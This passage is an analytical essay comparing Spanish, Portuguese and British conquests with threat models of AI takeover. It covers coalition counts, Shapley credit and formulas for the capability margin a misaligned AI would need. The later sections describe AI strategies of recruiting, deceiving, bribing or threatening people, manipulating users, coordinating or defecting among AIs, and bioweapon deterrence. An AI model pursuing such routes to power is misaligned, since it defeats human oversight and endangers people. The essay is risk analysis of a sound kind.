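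J. C. Sharman disagrees with Hoffman more fundamentally. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over the major powers of Asia and Africa before the later eighteenth century. The supposed revolution in European warfare produced large, drilled armies, but the forces Europeans sent overseas were small and hardly resembled them. In Asia, these forces mostly kept to the sea, which the rulers of the great land empires cared little about, and deferred to those rulers on land. Hoffman himself accepts, drawing on the historian Tonio Andrade, that by 1700 European warships were probably better than Chinese ones but European infantry drill was not. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether one is comparing navies or infantry, and in which century. Sharman's argument fits Bengal before Clive better than it fits Cusco, where a large battlefield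 edge is hard to deny.

Andrew Phillips's *How the East Was Won* (2021) compares the British conquest of India with the Mughal conquest of India and the Manchu conquest of China. All three conquerors were greatly outnumbered outsiders, and Phillips argues that they built coalitions by similar means, sorting people into cultural groups and offering each a recognised place in the new order. The Manchu case counts against the view that allies follow superior technology. The Manchus had learned much of their gunnery from Chinese defectors, and in 1644 a Chinese general let them through the pass that protected Beijing because he wanted help against a rebel army. But they had excellent cavalry and had been beating Chinese armies for decades, so they could look like winners without a technological lead.

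### Who recruited whom

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay described the relationship between the Spaniards and their allies as mutual exploitation. On this view, crediting Cortés with an advantage in recruiting allies is misleading, because the Tlaxcalans recruited him. The Oxford University Press blog post describes a related distortion in Mexico. People there rejected the story of a few heroic Spaniards and credited the Indigenous fighters, but this led to another myth, that the Tlaxcalans had betrayed their own people. Tlaxcala and the Aztecs were old enemies and would not have considered themselves one nation.

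Hyderabad, a large state in southern India, is a clearer example of a local ruler recruiting Europeans. According to Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, its court regarded the first British representatives, from 1779, as possible clients or at best auxiliaries. The British had to follow Indo-Persian diplomatic custom, and the Nizam, the ruler, would cooperate only if they supplied troops to use against his Indian rivals. If we counted the troops on each side in his wars, the Company's men would have been his auxiliaries. He got the troops, but a treaty of 1798 also required him to dismiss his French officers and pay for a permanent force under the Company's command. Hyderabad survived as a state, but the British controlled its foreign relations.

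The historian Ronald Robinson built a theory of empire on bargains like this. In a 1972 essay subtitled *Sketch for a Theory of Collaboration*, he asked how a handful of European officials managed to manipulate the varied societies of Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist elites later persuaded them to leave. His answer to both was that local collaborators helped to create empires, preserve them and eventually dissolve them. A conqueror must therefore keep renewing the bargain after winning, as the Americans failed to do in Afghanistan.

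Bührer and colleagues accept much of this but find Robinson's picture too simple. He concentrated on elites and divided everyone into colonisers and colonised, which leaves out many of the clerks, soldiers and interpreters who worked between the two. Bührer and colleagues prefer the word "cooperation" to his "collaboration", but warn that it can hide unequal and exploitative relationships. Colonial governments usually turned to violence when cooperation failed, and they often coerced declarations of consent to show rivals and their governments at home that local people supported them. A treaty or muster roll can therefore list as an ally someone who had no real choice. Such allies still count toward the size of a coalition, but the advantage in recruitment looks very different if half of them joined under threat.

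Some collaborators were aware of where the bargain might lead. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughals and the nawabs of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He worked for them even though he described how the Company's officials were draining Bengal of its wealth and thought the British would never understand Indian principles of government. The Tlaxcalans in 1519 had much less evidence of what their partners would become.

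There is good evidence that local allies often took the initiative, but those who start an alliance don't necessarily control its outcome. If each side had exploited the other equally, local rulers should have come out ahead about as often as their foreign partners. The Northern Alliance arguably did in 2001, but in Mexico, Peru and Bengal the foreigners ended up ruling their allies. Rajasinha of Kandy recruited the Dutch against the Portuguese, and the Dutch kept the coast.

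Part of the explanation is that the core force could also recruit its defeated enemies. According to Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources*, tens of thousands of Aztecs joined Cortés after the fall of Tenochtitlan and helped him conquer a much larger area. Tlaxcala had been essential in 1521, but each new group of auxiliaries made the Spaniards less dependent on any one group. The Spaniards also put themselves at the top of existing systems of tribute and labour, so they could rule with few people of their own. By the 1570s, according to Hoffman's figures, Spanish America had about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry and eight to ten million Native Americans, so fewer than one person in fifty was Spanish.

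The Tlaxcalans may well have recruited Cortés. The Spaniards' greater advantage over them came later, when the Aztecs had been defeated and the Spaniards could find other partners more easily than the Tlaxcalans could. The force ratio at the siege of Tenochtitlan does not measure that advantage.

### Whether any outsider would have found allies

Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments* states that politics "proved decisive" in the Aztec defeat and credits Cortés with shrewdly exploiting the empire's tensions. A sceptic could agree that politics was important but deny Cortés the credit, because if the Aztecs' subjects and enemies were desperate for help, another foreigner with a few hundred armed men might have done just as well.

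Hoffman replies that every early modern state was divided, including those that did the conquering. Other Spaniards killed Pizarro himself. Anyone could in theory exploit such divisions, so they cannot by themselves explain who did. This is fair about division in general, but some divisions were much deeper than others. In 1686 the East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire, then near its greatest extent. By 1690 the Company's envoys were asking the emperor for pardon, and the Company had to pay a fine. It conquered Bengal only after the empire had fallen apart. Infantry weapons and drill had also improved by then, so the empire's collapse may not be the only reason the Company did better, but it was surely a large part of it.

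In *Networks of Domination* (2014), Paul MacDonald asks which social conditions make conquest easy. According to *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), he thinks military superiority is a poor explanation because it predicts success everywhere, whereas some European campaigns were easy and others ended in disaster. He looks instead at conquerors' ties with local elites before the conquest and at those elites' ties with one another. Conquest should be easiest where conquerors already know many local leaders and those leaders have little to do with each other, and hardest where conquerors know few of them and they are closely connected.

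MacDonald tested this on nineteenth-century cases from India, southern Africa and Nigeria, using mainly British archives. He compared British successes and failures in three Indian states, and did the same for African chiefdoms. These comparisons hold the conqueror roughly constant while the local connections vary, which a comparison of Cortés with Clive cannot do. He then applied the theory to the failed American occupation of Iraq.

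Earlier ties matter, in MacDonald's view, because a newcomer cannot buy reliable help. He does not know who is trustworthy and who is taking the money until a better offer comes. Sousa seems to have had this problem, since he believed a forged letter about his most important commander, even though the Portuguese had by then been in Ceylon for most of a century and had plenty of local connections. Cortés had no connections in the Mexican highlands when he landed, yet within two years he had a large coalition. The political scientist Adria Lawrence, who reviewed MacDonald's book, notes a similar difficulty for his argument in the South African and Nigerian cases, where alliances formed during the conquest.

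She also points out that a conqueror can create the divisions he benefits from. In 1904 a Moroccan bandit named Raisuni kidnapped a group of Europeans and demanded control of Tangier in return for their release. The sultan objected that this would break up his territory and strengthen a violent man, but the French insisted that he give in. They wanted the hostages back and had no long-term plan to divide the country, yet the sultan's rivals gained. French pressure in these years also damaged trust built by earlier cooperation, so long acquaintance did not always make recruitment easier.

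But unity does not always protect a state. A ruler whom everyone obeys can organise resistance, but he can also surrender for everyone, as Lawrence notes of France in the Second World War. Atahualpa's captivity had a similar effect, because his orders restrained an army that might have ignored a less powerful captive. MacDonald replied to his reviewers that many factors affect conquest but that ties formed beforehand matter most. The cases here support his view that local politics is important more strongly than his claim that these ties matter most.

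Another outsider would therefore quite likely have found allies in central Mexico in 1519. An outsider even had an advantage over local powers, because he had no old quarrels with the people he approached. The Aztecs, by contrast, had to ask Tlaxcala for help after decades of war against it. But conquest takes more than finding allies, and the sceptic has not shown that any other captain would have got them to work together, survived the loss of most of them and had them come back.

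### Credit and headcount

How much credit the core force deserves also depends on whether another outsider was available. By Cortés's own figures, Spaniards made up about 1 percent of his coalition at the siege. It would be wrong to give them only 1 percent of the credit because they were few, or all of it because they ended up in charge.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the value of a joint result among the members of a coalition. For each order in which the members could join one at a time, the credit goes to the member who turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's *Shapley value* is the share of all possible orders in which he gets the credit.

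Suppose that a core force and four equally strong allies fight an empire. The coalition wins only if it includes the core force and at least *m* of the allies. The core force is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth. It makes the difference if at least *m* allies are already there, which is true when it comes in any position from *m* + 1 to 5. There are 5 − *m* such positions out of five, so its share is

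(5 − *m*)/5.

The four allies divide the remaining *m*/5 equally. For example, if two allies are enough, the core force makes the difference when it comes third, fourth or fifth, so its share is 0.6 and each ally's is 0.1.

| Allies needed | Core force's share | Each ally's share | Core force's share if all four allies could win without it | Core force's share if a second core force is available |
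|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.03 |

If the core force had 1,000 people and each allied army had 20,000, the core force would be 1.2 percent of the coalition in every row, but its share of the credit varies from nothing to 80 percent. Its share is highest when one ally is enough, because it can then replace any ally that asks for too much. When the core force needs all four allies, any of the five partners can prevent the victory by staying away, so they all get the same share.

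The last two columns drop the assumption that the core force is indispensable. If the four allies could have won alone, the core force makes no difference when it arrives fifth, and its share falls by 0.2. If a second core force could do the same job, the first makes a difference only when it arrives before the second. With two allies needed, its share then falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A sceptic who thinks any outsider could have filled the role is in effect arguing for the last column, and Hoffman for the column in which the core force is indispensable. The formula cannot decide between them, because whether the core force was indispensable is one of its assumptions.

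It also treats every order of joining as equally likely. Real allies had friends and enemies among the other allies, and some joined only because somebody else already had. An ally may also be needed for something other than fighting, as Cortés needed Texcoco to launch his ships. Above all, the core force's share is the same whether its partners need its horses or need an outsider to keep the peace between them. A high share would show that the Spaniards mattered a great deal, but not whether their advantage lay in battle or in recruiting allies.

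### The expeditions that failed

Four of the five cases in the table are mainly known as successes, and a list of famous conquests is a poor sample of attempted conquests. In an invented example, 100 expeditions set out, 90 find local allies, and ten conquer a state, all of them with allies. Only one in nine of the expeditions with allies succeeded, but someone who studied only the ten conquerors would see allies every time and might conclude that allies guarantee victory. The example would also be weak evidence that allies are necessary, because if each of the ten expeditions without allies had the same one-in-nine chance, all ten would still fail about 31 percent of the time.

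The Spanish expeditions to Florida are a useful comparison because they had much the same weapons and some of the same men as the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched about 300 men inland. They ran short of food, fought the Apalachee and tried to escape along the coast in homemade boats. Four of the men eventually reached Mexico.

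Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. He landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and over 200 horses, a larger Spanish force than Pizarro had taken to meet Atahualpa. Like Pizarro, he seized local rulers, in his case to make their people provide food and porters. He also had an advantage in battle. Chroniclers claimed that about 2,500 Indigenous people and some 20 Spaniards died at Mabila, in what is now Alabama, although the Indigenous toll is probably too high and includes many people who died in a fire. In 1541 the chief of Casqui, west of the Mississippi, brought warriors to help him against a rival town. De Soto died the next year, and about half his men got back to Mexico in 1543 without having conquered anything.

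De Soto had horses, steel, experience, local rivalries and at least one willing ally, but no empire to take over. A captured chief could command a few towns, while Atahualpa could command millions of people. De Soto also kept moving in search of gold, which made him a poor protector. A chief who sided with him would soon have to face his neighbours alone, whereas the Tlaxcalans could expect Cortés to stay until the Aztecs fell. De Soto's failure counts against the view that either a battlefield edge or local division is enough for conquest. It is weaker evidence of what he could have done in a country with a rich capital and a large, established enemy.

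In Chile the Spaniards did stay, and they had thousands of Indigenous auxiliaries. The Mapuche of the south killed the governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. Their leader, Lautaro, had worked in Valdivia's stables and knew how the Spaniards used their horses. After another governor died in an ambush in 1598, the Spaniards lost all their towns between the Biobío river and the island of Chiloé within a few years. The Mapuche had acquired their own horses, and they remained largely independent until the Chilean army occupied their territory in the second half of the nineteenth century.

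They had no king and no capital, and an agreement with one group did not bind the next. MacDonald associates weak connections among local leaders with easy conquest, but here the lack of a central authority made conquest harder. Hoffman observes that Europeans generally had more trouble with less hierarchical societies, such as the Plains Indians, who adopted European weapons and fought a successful guerrilla war into the nineteenth century. A conqueror seems to have done best where several strong, organised states were hostile to one another. He could make an agreement with one, expect its army to turn up, and then take over the government of another.

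Failures became rarer as European weapons improved. Gresham College's *From Conquest to Control* treats Italy's defeat in Ethiopia in 1896 as an exception in a decade when European powers were establishing control over most of Africa. The Italians had several thousand Eritrean soldiers and had tried to win over some of the emperor Menelik's regional lords. But those lords marched with Menelik, who had also bought large numbers of modern rifles. He brought about 100,000 men to the decisive battle at Adwa, against fewer than 20,000 in the Italian army. Menelik had the advantage in recruitment, and his rifles had removed much of the Italians' battlefield advantage.

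Hoffman also lists the Angolan kingdom of Ndongo among the places that the Spanish and Portuguese failed to conquer. The Portuguese had African auxiliaries there from early on, but an alliance of Ndongo and its neighbour Matamba defeated them badly in 1590. They did much better after 1617, although their weapons had changed little since 1590. A new governor allied with the Imbangala, bands of professional raiders from the south, and together they sacked Ndongo's capital. But one Imbangala leader, Kasanje, soon broke with the Portuguese and founded a kingdom further inland.

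## What the count implies for the capability margin an AI would need

Pizarro took 168 men to Cajamarca and De Soto took more than 600 to Florida, so the size of a core force is a poor guide to what it can conquer. Writers on AI risk face a similar problem when they estimate the *capability margin*, how far an AI's abilities or resources must exceed its opponents' for a takeover to succeed. Kokotajlo used the conquests to argue that many of his colleagues had greatly overestimated this margin.

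### "More power than the rest of the world combined"

In a comment beneath his essay, Kokotajlo named two of the people he was answering: Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. As he summarised their view from conversation, an entity needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over, so it must either start out about as strong as China or the United States or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. In their view, the second route is unlikely because rapid progress in AI would probably be spread over many companies and countries.

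He later described a related "China argument". China is far more capable than any individual human, yet it cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than the most capable human before it could.

Neither Grace nor Christiano seems to have defended the rule in print in quite this form. Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) comes close to the second half of the summary. He expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy before the strongest ones arrived, so a newcomer would face a world that was already very powerful. A project twelve months ahead might still gain a decisive advantage, but getting that far ahead would be about as hard as building aeroplanes thirty years before anyone else. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) he described a catastrophe with no dominant AI, in which people hand over more and more of their affairs to many systems and can't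 recover when a crisis makes those systems fail together. Grace's published doubts, from 2022, are mainly about whether individual intelligence leads to power. She argued that humans rule over other animals because they cooperate and pass on knowledge, so outthinking one person wouldn't make an AI a match for humanity. She also gave Kokotajlo feedback on a draft of his essay.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) accepts the rule that AIs would need enough machines and weapons to defeat the rest of humanity together. It argues that the danger is real because AIs could get them.

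### Each victory brings allies

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo describes takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror defeats his rivals one at a time, and each victory brings him allies for the next battle. He also offers people a better *Schelling point* (an option each person chooses because they expect the others to choose it too) than rival claimants do. Kokotajlo proposes this account in place of a "simple model" in which an AI appears in a laboratory with hardly any money or equipment, so only godlike intelligence or technology could make it stronger than everybody else.

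Reputation can help with this before any fighting. Kokotajlo noted in the comments that all three conquerors he discussed benefited from claiming to represent a powerful state that would soon send more men, though the men who came in Cortés's case had orders to arrest him. An AI might similarly tell people that every later AI will give them the same advice, so they may as well get along with this one.

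In his essay, Kokotajlo suggests picturing humans against humans who have AI advisers, rather than humans against robots. The advised faction wins, and the advisers become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. This scenario leaves open how the advisers gain control. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes one possible way, in which AI assistants give their users biased information and manipulate them emotionally, while the users delegate more and more important decisions, until the assistants effectively control large corporations or other influential organisations.

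In a discussion after the talk, Kokotajlo said that, given only a list of the conquistadors' assets, he would have guessed that they could beat a force ten times their size, but they had beaten empires four orders of magnitude larger. He wondered whether that gap could be turned into a multiplier for AI. Another participant replied that a multiplier is the wrong kind of model if one conquest helps with the next. Conquest would then resemble an epidemic. Once the conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, how much he conquers depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on how large the advantage is. Kokotajlo agreed and called his idea a "non-starter".

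A core-force count of a thousand to one leaves out the allied troops who fought alongside the conquerors. An AI might not find as many allies, so the count does not show that an AI with a thousandth of the world's power could take the rest.

### The margin with recruits and neutrals

A simple model shows how much the margin depends on recruitment. Suppose that power adds up like money. All human power together equals 1, and the AI's own power is *a*. The AI recruits a share *r* of human power, a share *n* stays neutral, and the rest, 1 − *r* − *n*, opposes it. The AI's side is stronger if

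*a* + *r* > 1 − *r* − *n*,

which is the same as

*a* > 1 − 2*r* − *n*.

Recruits count twice, like the lascarins who changed sides in 1630, and neutrals count once.

| Share recruited (*r*) | Share neutral (*n*) | Share opposed | Power the AI must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
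| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first row is the view Kokotajlo argues against, and it is correct if nobody helps the AI and everyone resists it. Three of the other rows give the same margin of 0.2, although nearly a third of human power fights for the AI in one of them and none does in another. In the last row, the recruits can match the opposition without the AI, so its own strength hardly matters.

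The China argument fits the same formula. A country with a fifth of the world's power would need 2*r* + *n* to exceed 0.8, and a country that openly tried to rule the world would probably drive most others into an alliance against it. The argument is therefore sound for an entity that other powers recognise as a threat and unite against, but much weaker for one that can win over part of the opposition or keep it divided.

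If power is measured in soldiers, the formula can be applied to two of the conquests. At Plassey there were about 52,000 Indian soldiers, of whom 4 percent served the Company and 73 percent stood idle. Clive's Europeans therefore had to supply more than 19 percent of the total Indian strength, but their number equaled only 2 percent of the Indian soldiers. Each had to be worth ten Indian soldiers, or fewer if the sepoys were better than the men they fought. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, on Cortés's figures, allies made up 48 percent of the Indigenous warriors. The Spaniards had to supply a little over 3 percent of the total Indigenous strength, but their number equaled 0.6 percent of the warriors, so each had to be worth between five and six. Recruitment had removed nearly all of the original margin, but the Europeans still had to supply several times the strength of an ordinary force their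 size.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats power as a single quantity, which it isn't. An AI that controls a fifth of the world's money can't simply use it to offset a fifth of the world's missiles. A person's importance also depends on their position, so a technician who can cut off a data centre's electricity may be more useful to either side than a regiment.

A majority of the public may therefore matter less than a small group in the right place. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote from 36 to 44 percent that March, but six months later he could do little to stop the military from defecting. The coup shows that a government can lose power even as its support grows, but only humans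 took part in it, and the comparison assumes that an AI could organise something similar from a distance.

The shares in the formula also depend on the AI's power, because people often join the side they expect to win. Being stronger does not guarantee victory either, as the outnumbered Spaniards at Cusco showed.

The formula's most important omission may be timing. It adds up everyone's power at one moment, but a conqueror who fights his opponents separately only has to be stronger than the next one. Suppose the world consists of ten equal powers with 0.1 each, and an AI starts with 0.12. It defeats them one by one, losing nothing and gaining half the power of each. After six victories it has 0.42, and the four remaining powers have 0.40 combined. It has met the "rest of the world combined" standard after starting with about an eighth of the power that standard seemed to require.

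The defenders can prevent this by uniting early. After two victories, the AI has 0.22 and the remaining eight powers together have 0.8. The example also depends on each conquest adding at least as much power as it uses up. If each one used up 0.01 more than it added, the AI would fall to 0.10 after two victories and be no stronger than its next opponent.

Participants in the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk disagreed about which case is more realistic. One thought that newly conquered territory usually uses up more resources than it provides for about a generation. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés used his Indigenous troops for new expeditions almost immediately, and that there would be few empires if territory were usually a net loss. Asked why nobody had ever conquered the whole world, he said that communication gets harder with distance, and that a group holds together less well once outsiders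 are weak and far away. Another participant had found that large premodern empires seemed to reach a limit of roughly 60 million people. A network of AIs might have less trouble with distance, but its members and recruits might still not stay together after early victories.

### Two readings of the same count

The coalition count supports two opposite conclusions about AI. Kokotajlo concludes that a small AI could take over in mildly favourable conditions, because it can let people supply most of the force. Better software for drones, missile defence, intelligence and propaganda might be enough, and the AI would not need self-replicating nanobots or other godlike technology. He thinks that even in a world full of AIs that people control successfully, one that was better than the others, "but not that much better", might succeed.

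The opposite reading is that if a takeover needs the cooperation of large numbers of people, they can stop it by refusing. No conqueror in the five cases took and held a state with his core force alone. Pizarro could seize Atahualpa without allies, but he needed Inca enemies of Atahualpa to take Cusco. On this reading, the requirement that Kokotajlo wanted to relax now applies to recruitment instead of weapons, and an AI that cannot recruit still belongs in the first row of the table.

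These readings use the same formula but disagree about how easily an AI could raise 2*r* + *n*. The conquistadors found allies, but Kokotajlo's conclusion also requires that an AI could. Tlaxcala joined people it could bargain with, against a neighbour it had fought for almost sixty years. An AI would have to find similarly strong grievances, or work through people whose followers did not know they were ultimately serving an AI.

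Unknowing help is also a problem for the veto reading, because a veto depends on people's ability to recognise what they are being asked to do. A Tlaxcalan warrior knew that he was fighting beside Spaniards, but an employee who follows a plan drawn up by an AI adviser may think he is serving his company and not know that there is a war he could refuse to join.

To use their veto, people would also have to do more than refuse to help the AI. They would have to oppose it actively and in time, which is much harder to organise than a boycott. In the formula, an AI with 0.2 of human power needs no recruits if 80 percent of that power stays neutral. Mir Jafar never fought for Clive but was still more useful to him than all his sepoys.

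A conqueror would not have to persuade each person separately, because "mass cooperation" often meant that a few leaders cooperated and many people obeyed them. Three commanders kept 38,000 men out of the fighting at Plassey, and the Portuguese lost most of their lascarins when Jayavira was murdered. Modern states may be more resistant because soldiers and officials have legal duties beyond obedience to one commander, but in Chile the officers who defected took most of the armed forces with them.

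Even people who understand the danger may have reasons to give up their veto. Claire Zabel observes in her 2026 notes, *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, that Tlaxcala's early alliance with the Spaniards earned its people some exemptions from tribute, somewhat better positions under colonial rule and the right to bear arms. She asks whether they gained only at other Indigenous groups' expense, or whether everyone would have done a little better by following their example. If they gained only at others' expense, each group had a reason to ally with the Spaniards before its neighbours did, although all of them might have been better off if none had. An AI that rewarded its first supporters could put countries or companies in the same position.

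*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) treats human collaboration with AI in these terms, comparing the groups that AI might harm to military units that fight better when they support one another. It predicts that moral criticism of "collaborationists" will grow as the shared threat becomes clearer. Its examples of collaborationists include AI specialists who make money by replacing other people's jobs. This is a very loose use of the word, since such people are usually helping a company rather than a machine, but it suggests how *r* could grow without anyone declaring support for the AI.

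Zabel, who is not a historian, finds it very hard to say what Moctezuma should have done, even five centuries later. Killing Cortés might have gained time or provoked a worse reprisal. She thinks a weaker party does better if it coordinates well, quickly adopts the stronger party's technology, studies its factions and makes clear what the stronger party would lose in a fight. Māori, who had acquired muskets and built sophisticated fortifications, kept more of their land and political cohesion than Aboriginal Australians did, but still lost most of their land. British policy had also changed in the fifty years between the settlement of Australia and that of New Zealand. One reader thought a quick alliance with the Spaniards was clearly the best choice. Zabel replied that the Spaniards wanted gold and forced labour more than trade, and that the Aztecs couldn't easily have known what to expect.

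### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Aztecs had no Spaniards fighting for them, but defenders against a misaligned AI may well have other AIs on their side, as Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He writes that an AI's success depends on the strength of its opposition as well as its absolute ability, and that a world with advanced AI would have better means of detecting and resisting a misaligned one. A commenter on the essay *The Problem* similarly points out that if human-level AIs exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a world very different from today's.

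The formula can include these defenders. Let the AIs in human service have power *d*, of which a part *s* goes over to the misaligned AI. The condition becomes

*a* > 1 − 2*r* − *n* + *d* − 2*s*.

If *r* is 0.3, *n* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.5, the margin rises from 0.2 to 0.7 if all the defenders' AIs stay loyal. If half of them defect, the margin is still 0.2, so the defenders gain nothing from their AIs. If they all defect, the misaligned AI needs no power of its own.

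This was the central issue in a 2025 dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote in which misaligned AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that people could use defensive technology against engineered diseases, hacking and persuasion. According to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, this overlooks who would develop the defences. In the scenario, the best AIs all belong to one coalition, so they could fail to produce any defence that would stop them. This objection is fair for that scenario, but it depends on *s* being close to *d*, which someone who hopes for a balance of power would dispute.

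Carlsmith's later report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives one reason AIs might all defect at once. If AIs' values resemble one another's more than they resemble human values, an AI might work for a takeover by other AIs without any agreement with them. He leaves open whether their values would be that similar. The lascarins could desert together because they followed a common commander, but AIs with such values would not need one.

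People today also know about the conquests, whereas Atahualpa had never heard of Moctezuma. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, and its opponents could read about five centuries of similar attempts. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. But people do not always act on a danger they know about, and Carlsmith gives climate change as an example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, but the problem is still getting worse. He still expects that some early attempts by AIs to gain power would fail visibly, which could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements.

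Cortés had to recruit to enlarge his force, whereas software can be copied. Karnofsky assumes that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. By his estimate, whoever built the first human-level system, perhaps around 2036, could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to run more copies.

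If labour were the only source of power, his first generation of copies would have an *a* of 0.05 to 0.1. They would still need 2*r* + *n* to exceed 0.9, unless they multiplied first. If each copy used ten times as much computing power as he assumes, there would be a tenth as many. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* also objects that the hundreds of millions of AIs turn on their employer in a world with no apparent geopolitics, although governments would probably take a close interest in such a workforce.

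AI copies need computers, which people own, so Karnofsky brings human allies back at an early stage. AIs might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting servers and property for them, or promise those who help better treatment after the takeover. A human would officially own the site, so the authorities would find it hard to notice. These allies resemble the Texcocans who dug Cortés's canal more than the warriors who fought on the causeways. An AI might need very few of them, and only until it had a secure base.

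After that, an AI with robots might not need human fighters. This is the most serious objection to the veto reading, because all the historical evidence for a veto comes from conquerors who needed other people. Carlsmith notes that automated factories, vehicles and weapons would be easier for an AI to control than ones that require human labour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI populations under natural selection and finds that a population that depends entirely on humans to restore it can't outlast them, while a sufficiently autonomous one can keep expanding as humans decline. If there is a veto, it weakens as people automate the work that an AI would otherwise have to recruit them to do.

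Weapons of mass destruction could also lower the margin without any recruits. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman said that an AI able to produce bioweapons that could kill most humans would be "playing at the level of the superpowers". Nobody can safely attack a superpower, even though none is stronger than the rest of the world combined. In the formula, such deterrence mainly increases *n*, by giving potential opponents a reason to stay out. It doesn't make anyone obey, so the AI would still need partners for that. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (Patel 2023), the methods Shulman describes include offering technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate. In Hoffman's account of Mexico, weapons similarly made the alliance worth joining.

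### How published estimates use the margin

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to quantify this step. He divides the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six conditional probabilities. He gives a 65 percent chance that it will be possible to build the relevant kind of AI by then, 80 percent that there will be strong incentives to build it, and 40 percent that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people still want to use. He then gives a 65 percent chance that some of these systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, 40 percent that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, and 95 percent that such disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

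The capability margin belongs in the fifth step, where Kokotajlo thinks the 40 percent is too low. He links the low figure to the view that an AI must outmatch everyone else. Carlsmith's text doesn't support that diagnosis very well. Carlsmith rejects the idea that a single system has to dominate the world, and notes that chimpanzees are powerless although no single human rules the planet. He lists ways an AI might gain power, including paying, persuading and threatening people, and supporting particular politicians, companies or terrorists. He also considers arrangements in which humans share power with misaligned systems they can't defeat, though he doubits these would be stable. So he already accounts for human recruits, and his doubts about the fifth step come largely from the chance that people would notice and correct the problem in time.

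If the fifth step were 80 percent instead of 40, Carlsmith's original product would rise from about 5 percent to 10, and at 100 percent it would be about 13. A veto that cut the step to 10 percent would reduce the product to 1.3. These differences are large for anyone deciding what to do about AI, but small compared with the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers. Participants in the discussion of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* mention the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002 percent, 250,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's original figure. Ben Garfinkel's probabilities implied 0.4 percent, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of percent. He suspected that multiplying so many steps had pushed the result down. Kokotajlo made a similar complaint, and his own estimate was somewhat higher than the product of his six numbers.

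The steps also depend on the margin. An AI that recruits well can do more damage before anyone stops it, which raises the fourth probability as well as the fifth. It may also impress customers more, so that more people want to deploy it. A reader who accepts Kokotajlo's argument about allies should therefore raise more than one probability, and a reader who believes in the veto should lower more than one.

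Karnofsky argues that defeat is possible but doesn't estimate its probability. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, and that these would balance one another. He answers that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This is a core-force count, with every AI on one side and every human on the other, although his own scenario has humans working for the AIs and AIs apparently working for humans. His answer holds if the AIs are willing to coordinate against people, which he states as an assumption. If they aren't, the total number of AIs doesn't show how many would be on each side, just as the total number of Indigenous warriors in Mexico doesn't show how many fought against the Spanish.

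According to *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day, in the same 2023 interview. In the 2000s he might have said 10 percent, partly because he expected much more time to prepare. His estimate rose because progress was faster and preparation time had been lost, not because he changed his view of the margin.

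More recent work has not settled on a figure. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will disempower humanity by 2100, on the premises that people can build AI capable of doing so, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, and that it will try. The first premise assumes a sufficient capability margin without specifying its size. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an AI that copies itself across the internet, steals information to gain bargaining power, or persuades people to leave it plugged in. It quotes the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that the evidence rules out great confidence in either direction, whether that the existential risk from misaligned power-seeking is large or that there is none.

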